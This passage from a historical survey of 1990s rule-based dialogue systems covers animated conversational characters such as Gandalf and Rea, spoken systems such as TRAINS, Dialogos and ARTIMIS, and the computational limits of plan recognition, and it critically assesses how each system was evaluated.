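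Gaze worked differently, because people don't look away at the start of every turn. The rules set when a glance or a nod was possible, and a probability determined whether it happened. When George or Gilbert paused within a turn, for example, he might look at the listener. After 0.2 seconds the listener might look back or nod, but was less likely to if the speaker had not looked. The speaker then looked away to keep the turn.

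Cassell, Torres and Prevost (1997) later linked gaze to meaning as well. They divided an utterance into its theme, which is what it is about, and its rheme, which is what the speaker adds. If the question is how much George withdrew, the rheme of "George withdrew fifty dollars" is "fifty dollars". From experimental data, they concluded that speakers frequently look away as a theme begins and usually look towards the hearer as a rheme begins. Under their rule, the speaker always looks away when the theme also begins the turn.

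The dialogue was stilted. When asked "Do you have a blank check?", George answers "Yes, I have a blank check", and Gilbert then asks whether he has an account for it. Cassell and colleagues explained that their planner made none of the inferences that let people skip steps, so the characters had to mention every step. Allen's railway clerk program, which had no animated face, had drawn such inferences more than a decade earlier. A person still had to supply movements that stand in for a word, such as nose-wrinkling. The program also worked too slowly for live conversation, and *Animated Conversation* reports no test with viewers. The program was mainly useful for checking theories of gesture, because a programmer has to turn the observation that hands and voice go together into a rule for which word gets which gesture, and anyone can then see where the result looks wrong.

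### A talking face at Sony

At Sony's computer science laboratory in Tokyo, Katashi Nagao and Akikazu Takeuchi gave a face to a program that answered live users' spoken questions about the company's computers. Their paper *Speech Dialogue with Facial Displays* (1994) describes a boy's face built from about 500 polygons, with 16 simulated muscles. The program knew 34 nouns, 8 verbs and 4 adjectives. It recognised speech with a probabilistic model of sounds, but used hand-written knowledge to interpret the result and infer the user's plan.

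Their rules attached a facial display to each of about 15 situations. If the program could not recognise what the user said, it lowered the eyebrows to signal "not confident". If several interpretations scored almost equally, it raised them. It responded to a question outside its subject with a shrug, and to thanks with a smile. In one sample dialogue the user says only "uh …", and the face looks unsure while the voice says, "I beg your pardon."

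To make the movements look natural, the program changed each muscle setting *f* according to

*f*′ = *a* − *f*

where *a* is the target and *f*′ is the rate of change. The further the face is from its target, the faster it moves. It covers about 63% of the distance in the first unit of time and 23% in the second, so an expression appears quickly and then settles.

Most of these displays showed users something about the program's state that they could not otherwise see. To test whether this helped, Nagao and Takeuchi had 32 volunteers each hold two conversations of up to ten minutes, asking about the functions and prices of Sony's products. One conversation used the face, and the other replaced it with short written phrases such as "I am not confident". One group started with the face and the other with the phrases. A conversation scored better if the volunteer covered more topics in less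 time.

The volunteers who had the face did better in the first conversation. They also did better over both conversations, even though they had no face in the second. But Nagao and Takeuchi found little difference between all the conversations with the face and all those without it. They had expected a difference, and concluded that practice helped as much as the face did.

The design could have hidden a benefit of the face, because people who learned to use the program by starting with the face would also have done well in their second conversation, with the written phrases. The first conversations are therefore the best comparison. Even there, the measure of success is doubtful, because Nagao and Takeuchi classified conversations as "smooth" or "dull" partly by which displays had appeared. A user whose speech the program recognised well would have seen fewer "not confident" faces, so their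 conversation would have been more likely to count as smooth. The volunteers were also fairly experienced with computers. In the abstract of their earlier paper on the experiment, from 1993, Takeuchi and Nagao state without qualification that conversation with the face was more successful, a stronger claim than the later account supports.

### Fast rules and slow rules

The Sony program waited for the user to finish, then worked out a response and delivered it. Kristinn Thórisson, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called this the "vending-machine" style of interaction. People, by contrast, glance and nod while the other person is still talking, and say "um" while working out an answer.

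Thórisson's first attempt, J.Jr., reacted to a user's gestures, gaze and intonation by looking, taking turns and giving short signs of attention. He found it difficult to extend, and could not easily connect its quick reactions to slower reasoning about what the user meant. His next design, Ymir, therefore separated the rules into layers:

- The reactive layer produced the quickest responses, such as a glance.
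- The process control layer managed the course of the conversation, including whose turn it was.
- The content layer interpreted what the user said and found an answer. It had one body of knowledge about conversation and another about the subject.

Each layer could request an action without waiting for the others, and a scheduler turned the requests into movements, so the character could look at the user or hesitate while the content layer was still working. A single planner of the kind that drove Gilbert and George would have had to finish its reasoning before the character could do either.

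Thórisson built a character this way, called Gandalf, that talked with users about a graphical model of the solar system and operated the model for them. He reports that Gandalf could hold a fluid face-to-face dialogue. But the knowledge in its content layer was narrow, and he left many problems of language understanding to others.

Thórisson could switch off parts of the program, so he and Cassell could test which signals mattered. *The Power of a Nod and a Glance* (Cassell and Thórisson, 1999) describes how people talked to three versions of the character. All three responded to the content of what the user said. The second also gave "envelope feedback", signals about the conversation itself such as a nod or a glance. The third gave emotional expressions instead. They had predicted that envelope feedback would matter much more than emotion, and the results supported this.

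This experiment is better evidence than Sony's that a face is useful, because its three versions differed only in the kind of feedback the character gave. However, no version gave both kinds, so the experiment can't show whether emotion would help a character that already nods and looks in the right places. A conversation about planets also gives little reason for emotion, and the result might be different for a character that breaks bad news.

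### Rules for emotion

The face rules in this period generally took the emotion as given. Pelachaud's program could make a character look frightened, but a person had to specify that it was frightened. *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988), by the psychologists Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, offered a way to derive the emotion. It defined 22 types of emotion by how a person judges events against goals, people's actions against standards, and objects against tastes. For example, an event that is bad for someone else leads to pity if the person judging it likes them and to gloating if not. Clark Elliott turned the theory into a program, the Affective Reasoner, in the early 1990s. His simulated agents had their own goals, standards and preferences, so the same event could make one happy and another angry. As with plan operators, a person had to write down everything an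 agent cared about in advance.

### A nod is not always feedback

Cassell's group at the same institute then built Rea, a life-sized estate agent shown on a projection screen, which combined Gandalf's live conversation with the planned speech and gesture of Gilbert and George. Two cameras followed the user's head and hands, and a microphone picked up speech. Cassell, Timothy Bickmore and others first described the system in 1999.

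Nagao and Takeuchi had linked each situation directly to a display. Rea's builders distinguished a behaviour, such as a nod, from its conversational function, such as giving feedback, because the same behaviour can have different functions. According to Cassell and Bickmore (2003), a nod can give feedback, greet someone or emphasise a word, and a short "mhm" can also give feedback. The program translated what the user did into functions, decided on a response in terms of functions, and only then chose a behaviour to carry it out.

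If the user starts to gesture while Rea is talking, the program treats this as a request for the turn, lets the user interrupt, and resumes when it can. The rule for giving up a turn refers only to the function, asking for the turn, and not to the gesture that performs it. The builders could therefore connect another behavior to the same function without changing the rule. Timing also affects interpretation, since the meaning of a nod depends on where it falls in an utterance, to within about 200 milliseconds.

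Conversational functions were also divided into those that convey content and those that keep the conversation going. Rea could describe a house in words while using its face and hands to hold the turn or check that the user was following.

### When to talk about the weather

Estate agents have to ask strangers how much money they have. Cassell and Bickmore treated this as a problem of "face" in the sociologist Erving Goffman's sense, roughly the public image a person wants others to accept. In Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness, the threat a speech act poses to someone's face depends on how much it imposes, the power one person has over the other, and the social distance between them.

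After studying how estate agents and opticians talk with their clients, Cassell and Bickmore added two more sources of threat. One is a topic too intimate for the relationship, as when a stranger in the street asks how much is in your bank account. The other is a remark unrelated to what came before, as when you tell a colleague about a frightening person on the underground and she offers you coffee instead of reacting. The offer is rude only because of its timing.

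Small talk can reduce both threats. It starts with safe subjects, gives people practice in agreeing with each other, and can lead gradually to a delicate topic. Bickmore and Cassell (2000), in *How about this weather?*, explain why they did not plan it with STRIPS. A STRIPS goal is either achieved or not, whereas politeness is a matter of degree, and a speaker has to balance it against getting the job done. Rea used a network in which each possible question or remark was a node that gained or lost activation according to:

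- closeness, a number representing how well Rea and the user know each other, with a minimum for each topic;
- whether the remark stays on the current topic or moves towards a desired one;
- whether the user is likely to know about the subject, as with the weather or the room they are in;
- how far the remark serves Rea's task of finding out what housing the user needs.

The program chose a remark whose logical preconditions held and whose activation had passed a threshold. So if closeness was too low for a question about money, it made small talk first. It also used small talk to approach a subject gradually, for instance moving from the weather to Boston's weather and then to property in Boston.

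By changing the weights, Bickmore and Cassell produced three different estate agents, all of which asked the same six questions about housing:

| Version | Change | Remarks of small talk | First question about money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | none | 6 | 11th utterance |
| Impolite | closeness counts for less | 0 | 2nd utterance |
| Chatty | the task counts for less | 18 | 11th utterance |

In the normal version, the character complains about the microphone, talks about a meeting, and asks where the user wants to live and how many bedrooms are needed. It then remarks that Boston has become expensive, which increases closeness and introduces the subject of money, before asking, "Anyway, what can you afford?" The word "anyway" marks the return to business, as Grosz and Sidner had described.

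The rules depended much less on what the user said than this suggests. Rea led the whole interview, and after many of its small-talk remarks the program registered only that the user had replied. Its estimate of closeness rose simply because small talk had taken place, so a user who grumbled back could have counted as a closer acquaintance than one who had not yet spoken. This is similar to ELIZA's "Please go on", although Rea's builders had a theory of why such remarks were worth making.

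### Did small talk win anyone's trust?

By this time there was reason to doubt that animated characters helped at all. Bickmore and Cassell, in *Relational Agents* (2001), cite a review by Doris Dehn and Susanne van Mulken, who found the benefits for users' performance and engagement debatable. The reviewers also noted that almost none of the characters made real use of their bodies. Rea, an animated estate agent, was meant to be a fairer test because that job depends on trust and small talk.

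Bickmore and Cassell assigned each participant to one of two versions of Rea. One asked only about housing, and the other added a normal amount of small talk. Rea interviewed each participant and showed them two virtual apartments. Participants then filled in a questionnaire with a standard measure of trust, questions on how likeable, competent and intelligent Rea seemed, and a question about how much rent they would pay for one of the apartments. A hidden person controlled Rea so that speech recognition errors couldn't affect the results. The researchers also removed jokes and personal disclosures from the small talk, in case these also affected the results.

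These precautions make the comparison cleaner, but they also mean that the experiment tested only the strategy of making small talk, not the whole program. If Rea had used its own speech recogniser, misunderstandings might have cancelled out the benefit of the small talk. The small talk was also blander than in the published dialogues, where Rea complains about its voice and the engineer responsible for it.

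In a pilot study, people liked and trusted Rea more when it made small talk. In the full study, Bickmore and Cassell found a narrower effect, on trust among extroverted users. This is plausible, since other researchers had already shown that people's reactions to a computer character depend on their own personality. But it doesn't support small talk as a general rule. Rea's planner kept track of topics, closeness and the task, and could not represent whether the user enjoyed chatting.

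## How well did complete systems work with real users?

A complete system has to recognise speech, interpret it, decide what to do and reply within seconds, without the hidden operator used in Rea's trial. A mistake at any stage can disrupt the later ones. During the 1990s, several groups tested such systems with people who had not built them. In the best-documented trials, these people were recruits with assigned tasks, so most of them did not actually need a train or a working circuit.

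### A circuit with a missing wire

The Circuit Fix-It Shop, built at Duke University, talked people through repairing a circuit from a hobby kit. The circuit had twenty wires and was supposed to make a small display flash 1 and 7 alternately. The experimenters removed one or two wires, and the user had to find what was missing and replace it. The program had no direct access to the circuit, so the user had to report every observation.

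Smith, Biermann and Hipp (1995), in *An Architecture for Voice Dialog Systems Based on Prolog-Style Theorem Proving*, explain how it decided what to say. The program treated the repair as a theorem to prove. As in the programming language Prolog, it proved a goal by proving the conditions that a rule listed for it. One rule concerns a switch, sw1:

observeposition(sw1, X) ← find(sw1), reportposition(sw1, X)

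To establish that the switch is in position X, the user must find the switch and report its position. There are three possibilities:

- The program already has both facts. The proof succeeds, and it says nothing.
- The user has found the switch but not reported its position. The program asks for the position.
- Both facts are missing. The program may have to explain where the switch is before it asks.

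Smith and colleagues used the term "missing axioms" for facts the program needed to complete a proof but did not have. The program spoke only to obtain these facts, so there was no conversation if it could complete the proof alone.

The program could suspend one part of a proof and return to it later, unlike ordinary Prolog, which works through a proof in a fixed order. In one dialogue, it tells the user to set a knob, the user says "Okay", and they move on to connecting a wire. When the user then asks, "Which knob?", the program deletes its assumption that the user could find the knob, returns to the earlier subject and describes where the knob is. It kept every proof, finished or not, in case the user came back to it, whereas Grosz and Sidner's model removes a finished topic from its stack.

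The program also had four settings for who led the conversation. Smith and Gordon, in *Effects of Variable Initiative on Linguistic Behavior in Human-Computer Spoken Natural Language* (1997), illustrate them with a user who says "the light is off" when the program wants the switch up:

| Setting | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Directive | tells the user to put the switch up |
| Suggestive | asks where the switch is when the light is off |
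| Declarative | mentions that the light is on when the switch is up |
| Passive | acknowledges the remark |

The 1991 trial compared the directive setting, in which the system led, with the declarative one, in which the user led. The participants were eight Duke undergraduates who had studied some computer science but weren't majoring in electrical engineering. Each spent over an hour training the speech recogniser and then practised on four problems. In two later sessions they attempted up to ten problems with each setting, and half the students started with each one. They were limited to a vocabulary of 125 words. They had to plan each sentence before speaking, begin it with the word "verbie" and end it with "over". The trial produced 141 dialogues and 2,840 user utterances.

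| | User led | System led |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 75 | 66 |
| Problems completed | 60 (80%) | 58 (88%) |
| Average time to complete one | 4.5 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| User's utterances per dialogue | 10.7 | 27.6 |
| Utterances recognised word for word | 44% | 53% |
| Utterances interpreted correctly | 75% | 85% |
| Messages from the experimenter | 174 | 100 |

Users who led were faster because they did much of the work without discussing it. Testing the repaired circuit took an average of 5 utterances, counting both sides, compared with 23 when the system led. But users who led spoke in longer sentences, which the recogniser handled worse. Their lower completion rate is a little misleading, because faster work left time for more attempts, and the number of repaired circuits was almost the same. Most of the 23 failures were dialogues that the experimenter stopped after 10 or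 15 minutes without success. Misrecognised speech caused 13 of the 23 failures.

Users noticed whether they or the system was leading. Those who finished with the system leading gave an average rating of 4.1 out of 5 to the statement that it had too much control at the end, while those who finished by leading it themselves gave an average of 2.5.

The experimenter's messages to participants make the results hard to interpret. He sat behind the participant and watched a log of the recogniser's output. When one participant said "the circuit is working", the recogniser produced "faster it is working", and the program understood only "faster". The experimenter was then allowed to say, "Due to misrecognition, your words came out as faster," but not to tell the participant what to do about it. He gave such a message about once every 15 utterances. He gave other messages, such as a reminder to say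 "verbie" or to be patient, about once every 33 utterances. Patience was needed because a reply could take up to 30 seconds. The program therefore achieved its overall completion rate of 84% with help from a person who pointed out its worst mistakes, and nobody ran the trial without that help.

The average also obscures a difference between users. Four of the eight together solved 79 of their 80 problems, while the other four solved 39 of 61.

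In *Spoken Natural Language Dialogue Systems*, a review of Smith and Hipp's book about the program, Traum praised the careful analysis but found the conversations unnatural in places. When the program was leading the conversation and got an answer it couldn't use, it tended to ignore the answer and repeat its question. One of the theory's main promises was that predicting what the user might say next would help the program correct recognition errors. Traum noted that in the recorded dialogues, the predictions only helped it choose between interpretations that already scored equally well. The larger improvement, from 50% of utterances recognised perfectly to 81.5% interpreted correctly, seems to have come mainly from a parser that looked for the grammatical sentence closest to the recogniser's output.

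### Routing trains with and without a keyboard

At the University of Rochester, James Allen's group wanted a system that people could use with almost no training and without restrictions on what they said. When they started in November 1994, they didn't know whether this was possible. *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue* (Allen, Miller and colleagues, 1996) describes the result, TRAINS-95. The user saw a map with three trains and had to get trains to three given cities by the quickest routes, avoiding delays. The builders deliberately made the route planner weak so that the user and the system had to work together. It couldn't find a route of more than four hops without help, and it chose at random among the routes it found.

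Allen knew that the general plan recognition he had helped invent would be too slow for live conversation. His group kept the overall structure of a plan-based system but replaced the general reasoning with rules about train routes.

They also put a statistical corrector between the recogniser and the parser. Given the recogniser's output *o*, it looked for the word sequence *s* that maximised

P(*o* | *s*) × P(*s*)

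where P(*s*) is the probability that a user would say *s*, and P(*o* | *s*) is the probability that the recogniser would turn *s* into *o*. The group estimated both from transcripts of earlier conversations. When a user said "Let's go via Detroit", the recogniser produced "let's go P M to try", and the corrector changed "to try" to "to Detroit". By the mid-1990s, then, a leading rule-based dialogue system was relying on statistics for both recognising speech and repairing the result.

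The hand-written rules had to cope with the errors that remained. In one dialogue, the user rejects a route and says, "No. Let's take the train from Detroit to Washington via Cincinnati." The system hears "now" instead of "no" and loses Cincinnati altogether. The sentence now looks like an instruction to extend the route, but the rules find two problems with this:

1. The train is no longer in Detroit according to the plan, so the route can't be extended from there.
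2. No other train is in Detroit, so the user can't mean a different one.

The system concludes that the user is correcting the route. It has just mentioned delays in two cities, so it guesses that he wants to avoid them and plans a route around them. The user accepts the new route and forgets about Cincinnati. Allen and colleagues preferred such guesses to clarifying questions because they thought it was easier to correct a poor plan than to keep explaining a perfect one.

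Sixteen computer science students who had never used the system watched a tutorial of less than three minutes, practised briefly and did five tasks. They alternated between speech and keyboard for the first four tasks and chose which to use for the fifth. The speech recogniser had a word error rate of about 30%. Allen and colleagues could have reduced this to 20% by training its language model on their own dialogues, but they used one made for flight enquiries to test the rest of the system under harder conditions. About 5% of typed words contained errors.

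Users needed 68% as much time when speaking as when typing, and their routes were about equally good. Twelve of the sixteen chose speech for the last task. But seven of the 80 attempts missed their goals, all of them among the 44 that used speech, which gives speech a failure rate of about 16%. In four of these failures, the system misheard the user's rejection of a route as acceptance and treated every later correction as an extension of the route, so the train went past its destination. In the other three, the user wrongly believed the job was done.

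Allen and colleagues used the keyboard to vary the error rate, not to show that speech is better than typing in general. They concluded only that speech was workable in such tasks even with many errors. They also conceded that the success might be due to the simple subject and might "say little about the plan-based approach to dialogue". This seems right, since the general theory had provided the outline of the program but little of the reasoning that rescued the conversation about Cincinnati.

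### What happened when users changed their minds

The next version, TRAINS-96, added realistic distances and travel times and was supposed to make routes easier to change. In *TRAINS-96 System Evaluation*, Stent and Allen (1997) tested it on another sixteen newcomers, mostly undergraduates. They reused the five tasks, treated each person's first task as practice, and asked people to speak unless the system really wasn't understanding them.

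Of the 64 dialogues that counted, 17 ended without the goals being met, and the system crashed in another five. In seven of the 17, the user had reached all the goals and then lost at least one while trying to improve a route. One participant finished a task in two minutes and spent the next seven trying to change one of the routes. Users would phrase a request in five or six different ways, and the system would reject it each time. Stent and Allen blamed speech recognition for some of this, but in most cases blamed the planner or the part of the program that managed the conversation.

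The trial was also meant to test two features: a module that rejoined fragments of misrecognised sentences, and a display of what the recogniser had heard. Neither made a statistically significant difference, but the time people spent struggling with routes varied enough to hide most effects. Stent and Allen thought such an experiment needed at least 100 participants.

Stent and Allen left an extra, harder task out of their results. Users had to bring as many trains as possible to Scranton, with no route longer than 25 hours and no stretch of track used twice. Only two of the sixteen users met all the conditions, and Stent and Allen attributed this to luck because those two never asked the system how long the routes were.

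TRAINS-96 reused the tasks of TRAINS-95, so the two trials can be roughly compared. Not counting crashes, about 16% of spoken attempts failed in the TRAINS-95 trial and 27% in the TRAINS-96 trial, even though the later trial excluded everyone's first attempt. The instructions and the programs also differed, so the added features alone may not explain the gap. Still, it suggests that letting users do more with a system didn't automatically make it more useful.

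The group had meanwhile begun to separate general planning from knowledge about trains. They were developing a "shell" that recognised, evaluated and constructed plans in any subject, and left detailed searching to specialised programs. TRIPS, which followed in 1998, extended this work to planning the evacuation of an island. The figures from the train trials can't be applied to TRIPS, because its problem was harder and its users needed to revise plans as they went along, which had caused a lot of trouble in TRAINS-96.

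### Railway enquiries by telephone

The largest of these trials took place in Italy, where the telephone company's research centre in Turin built Dialogos to answer questions about train times. Albesano, Baggia and colleagues report in *Dialogos* that the system had a vocabulary of 3,471 words, of which 2,983 were names of places with stations. It had to collect the caller's departure point, destination, and date and time of travel. It asked for these in order but accepted any that the caller volunteered, much as GUS had.

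Dialogos also predicted what the caller would say next. If the caller said something else, the system treated this as a sign of an earlier misunderstanding and let the caller correct it. After repeated failures, it could ask for a single word, which is easier to recognise. Albesano and colleagues turned these predictions into separate statistical language models for different points in the dialogue. In a test on 2,040 utterances, these models cut recognition errors by 8.6% and misunderstandings by 10.9%, a clearer benefit than predictions had brought at Duke.

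The researchers recruited 493 people from all over Italy, aged from 18 to over 65, roughly half of them women. They asked each person to make three calls to plan a journey, with the cities fixed in the first call and freely chosen in the third. Most people called from home, but about a tenth called from streets, cars, stations and other noisy places. The calls produced 1,363 dialogues.

Dialogos succeeded in 71.7% of the calls, including those in which it missed the date or time and used a default, such as tomorrow. It recognised 61% of words correctly and understood 76% of sentences. Successful calls lasted about two minutes, including the time spent reading out the trains.

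Albesano and colleagues also gave a higher success rate, 84.4%, which leaves out calls that failed because the caller didn't cooperate. Such failures fell from 19.1% in the first call to 12.0% in the third, as people learned to do things like wait for the tone. Failures that the researchers attributed to the system rose from 12.5% to 16.8%, partly because callers who were free to choose asked for cities that weren't in the database. The rate of system failures therefore depended heavily on the task the researchers had set, and real train passengers also choose their destinations. The 71.7% figure is the better estimate of what callers experienced, because a caller who speaks before the tone still gets no answer. Albesano and colleagues concluded that realistic evaluation would need people using the system for their own purposes.

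### A program that reasoned from axioms

Dialogos had a fixed list of things to find out. France Télécom's research laboratory took nearly the opposite approach with ARTIMIS. Sadek, Bretier and Panaget (1997), in *ARTIMIS*, present it as a set of general axioms about rational behaviour, communication and cooperation, with a reasoning engine that applies them. One axiom of cooperation, as given by Sadek, in *Design Considerations on Dialogue Systems*, is

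B(*i*, I(*j*, φ)) ∧ ¬I(*i*, ¬φ) ⇒ I(*i*, B(*j*, φ))

B stands for belief and I for intention. If agent *i* believes that *j* intends φ, and *i* doesn't intend the opposite, then *i* intends *j* to come to believe φ. Suppose a caller wants to know whether the French weather service runs a certain telephone line:

1. The program interprets the utterance as the caller informing it that she wants to know this.
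2. It infers that she intends to know whether it is true.
3. It has no objection, so it adopts the intention that she should come to know.
4. It could achieve this by saying that the weather service runs the line or by saying that it doesn't, and it chooses whichever it believes.

Another axiom makes the program correct a user's belief if its data contradict it. If someone asks when the flight from Montreal to Tucson stops in Chicago, the program therefore replies that there is no such flight, even though no programmer wrote a rule for that question. Allen's railway clerk behaved the same way, but here the principles are stated as axioms. Sadek also found that full plan recognition took too much computation. He replaced it with special functions, such as one that looked for the nearest alternative when a request had no answer.

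The main application was a spoken directory of telephone information services for weather and jobs. It could interpret sentence fragments. For example, from the French for "I'd like … weather … for … Lannion", it inferred that the caller wanted the number of a service giving forecasts for that town. In a sample dialogue, the caller asks what the system can propose, but the recogniser identifies only the word "proposez". The system responds that there are eight kinds of specialised forecast and names two.

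In *Effective human-computer cooperative spoken dialogue* (1996), Sadek, Ferrieux and colleagues report trying out the ARTIMIS directory with inexperienced users. In his later overview, Sadek still described ARTIMIS as running in laboratory versions of several applications. The sample dialogues show that a program could converse by proving theorems about belief and intention, which the early plan-based programs had not shown with speech, but they don't measure how often callers got the number they wanted. The language in which ARTIMIS expressed its speech acts later became the basis of FIPA's standard for messages between programs.

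### Translating between two people

Verbmobil, a large German research project, used a computer to interpret between two people. Nübel's *End-to-End Evaluation in VERBMOBIL I* describes the first version, in which a German and a Japanese speaker arranged a business meeting in English. When either couldn't find the English words, they spoke their own language and the system translated. The project later added travel planning.

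The final Verbmobil system ran five translation methods side by side. One transferred meaning between languages, another worked from dialogue acts, and others were statistical or reused stored examples. The project's own book, *Verbmobil* (2000), reports that more than 80% of translations were approximately correct and that 90% of dialogue tasks succeeded. Task success was presumably higher because speakers could notice a bad translation and try again. In doing so, they did part of the work that Dialogos or TRAINS had to do alone.

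Both figures describe a system that combined several methods, so neither shows how well hand-written rules worked on their own. Ney, Och and Vogel (2001), who developed the statistical method, report that it made significantly fewer errors than the others in a large evaluation of complete translations. Their result applies to translation, where both the input and the desired output can be collected as examples. It doesn't settle which method is better when a system has to decide for itself what to say.

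### Why the scores can't be ranked

| System | Task | Users | Wording | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Fix-It Shop | repair a circuit | 8 trained students | 125 words, one sentence at a time | the program was satisfied with the repair | 118 of 141 |
| TRAINS-95 | route three trains | 16 students, briefly instructed | free | trains reached the right cities | 73 of 80, or 37 of 44 when spoken |
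| TRAINS-96 | the same, with distances and times | 16 newcomers, mostly students | free | the final plan met the goals | 42 of 64 |
| Dialogos | find a train time | 493 members of the public | free, 3,471 words recognised | the program obtained the cities, and the date and time or a default for one | 71.7% of 1,363 |
| Verbmobil | arrange meetings and travel | pairs of speakers | free | the speakers completed their task | 90% |

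Three of these trials yield the same success rate, but under different conditions. The Circuit Fix-It Shop completed 84% of its repairs while an experimenter pointed out mistakes. TRAINS-95 met its goals in 84% of spoken attempts with a deliberately poor planner. Dialogos succeeded in 84% of calls after the researchers removed the roughly 15% with uncooperative callers.

The recognition figures are no easier to compare. Duke counted a sentence with one wrong word as a failure, so its "50% recognised" could reflect a much lower word error rate. Rochester's 30% error rate and Italy's 61% accuracy both count individual words, and 61% accuracy normally corresponds to a 39% error rate. But the Italian system needed only four facts from each caller and could ask again for any it had missed. In TRAINS, mishearing a single "no" as "now" could do more damage than losing several words in a timetable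 enquiry.

Ranking the systems would have required testing them on the same tasks, with the same users and scoring. The American government's shared evaluations did this for simpler jobs such as flight enquiries, but a program built to repair circuits couldn't be tested on a task about trains.

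## What kept the rule-based systems small?

The Circuit Fix-It Shop covered only circuit repair, and Dialogos only train information. To move either program to a new subject, its builders would have had to rewrite most of its knowledge. A wider subject also meant more possible interpretations to search through and more ways for a misheard word to mislead the program. Some critics had a more fundamental objection and doubted that people act by carrying out plans at all.

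### Knowledge that somebody had to write

A plan-based program can recognise only the actions and goals that its builders have described. ATR, a research institute near Kyoto, had this problem when it tried to build a telephone interpreter. Its test conversations were calls to a conference office about fees, forms and registration. Myers (1990) reported in *A Design for a Disambiguation-Based Dialog Understanding System* how ATR's plan inference program, NP, handled these calls.

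If a caller asked the office to send a form, NP inferred that the office wanted to send it and predicted that it would. If a caller asked for a refund, NP predicted a refund by the same reasoning, but in the actual conversation the office refused. Every action in NP had a single set of effects that always followed, so the program could not represent a refusal. Cohen and Perrault had made the same simplification in 1979 by having the hearer want whatever he thought the speaker wanted.

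It was unclear how much knowledge a program needed. Myers listed fifteen steps between a request and its fulfilment, including that the office hears the request, understands it, likes to cooperate, has no conflicting wants or morals, and isn't busy. He could not say whether a program needed all fifteen or whether they would only get in the way.

NP also did not represent time. When the office said, "I will send you the form", the program recorded that the caller already had it. Otherwise it would have predicted that the caller would keep asking for the form. Real callers stop asking because they expect the form to arrive, but NP did not model such expectations. Myers thought that even a system limited to conference calls would need a huge dictionary of actions, and that this would still not be enough.

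Rule counts give some idea of the work involved. Each of Tambe's attack pilots had 1,575 rules, and STEAM could not supply most of them because they did not concern teamwork.

Users also couldn't tell which questions a program could answer. Glass's *Challenges for Spoken Dialogue Systems* describes JUPITER, a telephone weather service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Callers asked it about the average January rainfall in Guatemala and the time of the next high tide. These are reasonable questions for a weather service, but JUPITER had only short-term forecasts.

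The best solution was to separate general knowledge from knowledge of the subject, so that the next system could reuse the general part. STEAM, for example, applied its teamwork rules first to helicopters and then to football. Other groups built toolkits with ready-made pieces of dialogue for dates and addresses, and students built their own systems with one of these toolkits. New systems then took less work to build, but mostly in the parts that many subjects share. In 1999, Glass described the dialogue manager at his own laboratory as "still very much domain dependent". Developers usually wrote the dialogue strategy by hand, which was slow, and the result might not suit another subject.

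### How possible plans multiply

In Perrault and Allen's account, Sam needed five inferences to get from "Can you tell me the secret?" to Anna's goal. If three rules apply at each step, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible chains of five steps and 59,049 of ten. The program used Perrault and Allen's ratings to choose which partial plan to work on next, but the ratings could not guarantee that it would reach the right one quickly.

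Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, complained that reversed planning rules like theirs generate "staggering numbers of possible plans". His own program considered only plans that its designer had listed in advance. One of his examples has four:

| Plan | Steps |
|---|---|
| Hiking | go to the woods |
| Hunting | get a gun, go to the woods |
| Robbing a bank | get a gun, go to a bank |
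| Cashing a cheque | go to a bank |

In Kautz's program, someone who gets a gun must be planning either to hunt or to rob a bank, since no other plan on the program's list includes that step. If he then goes to a bank, he may be robbing it, or he may be cashing a cheque on the way to a hunting trip. The program selects the explanation with the fewest separate plans, which is robbery. If robbery is ruled out, it selects the hunting trip and the cheque instead.

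Kautz put the number of ways to group *n* observed actions into plans at around 2ⁿ in the worst case, which is about a thousand for ten actions and a million for twenty. A program can reduce this to roughly *n* by assuming that each new action continues the most recent plan it fits. Kautz noted that all earlier plan recognition systems made some version of this assumption. The assumption fails when people switch back and forth between plans, and most programs still could not follow such switching when Blaylock reviewed them in 2001.

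Kautz's list also required the designer to know every plan in advance. A program that built new plans by linking preconditions to effects would need less prior knowledge, but it could construct infinitely many plans. Designers therefore had to choose between writing down more knowledge and leaving the program more to search.

Theorists showed that planning itself was part of the difficulty. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the problem's size. No known method is fast for all such problems, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent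 planning*, identified conditions under which planning is undecidable, so that no program can give the right answer in every case.

Bylander's result holds even for simple actions, where no operator has more than two preconditions and two postconditions, as Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*. The full version of STACK, the block-stacking operator, is already that large. However, these results concern the hardest cases. Finding some way to stack blocks is easy, and a railway clerk who considers only boarding and meeting trains may never face a hard case. Still, builders could not expect one general planner to be fast in every subject.

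ATR's NP program shows the trade-off. It was fast partly because its actions could add facts but never remove them. Myers warned that if one action could undo another, the set of possible plans would normally be infinite and the program might never finish. Reasoning about likely topics before the conversation began made NP respond about ten times faster, but only if people then talked about those topics.

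### Letting the wording narrow the choice

A program could also save time by storing common forms, such as "Can you do X?", as standard ways of making a request, which it could then recognise in one step. But it still started from the literal meaning, so it treated "Are you able to do X?" the same way. Perrault and Allen had not been able to tell the two apart without bringing a sentence's wording into their ratings.

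In 1989 Elizabeth Hinkelman and Allen brought the wording in before the plan reasoning started. Hinkelman and Allen, in *Two Constraints on Speech Act Ambiguity*, describe rules that link features of a sentence to possible speech acts. A yes/no question suggests that the speaker is asking something, and "can you" suggests a request, but both leave other acts open. "Please" allows only requests and similar acts. The program combines these suggestions and drops any that contradict each other. Allen and Hinkelman, in *Using Structural Constraints for Speech Act Interpretation*, compare several ways of mentioning a rock:

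| Sentence | What the wording suggests | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
| "Can you lift that rock?" | a request to lift it, or a question about ability | any speech act |
| "Can you lift that rock, please?" | a request to lift it | similar acts, but not a command |
| "Are you able to lift that rock?" | a question about ability | any speech act, including a request |
| "Tell me whether you are able to lift that rock." | a question about ability | similar acts, but not a request to lift it |

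The program then checks each suggested reading against the situation. "I quit!" can be a resignation when the speaker says it to her boss, but not when she says it to a friend who doesn't employ her. If only one reading fits, the program accepts it. It uses general plan recognition only if several readings fit or none does.

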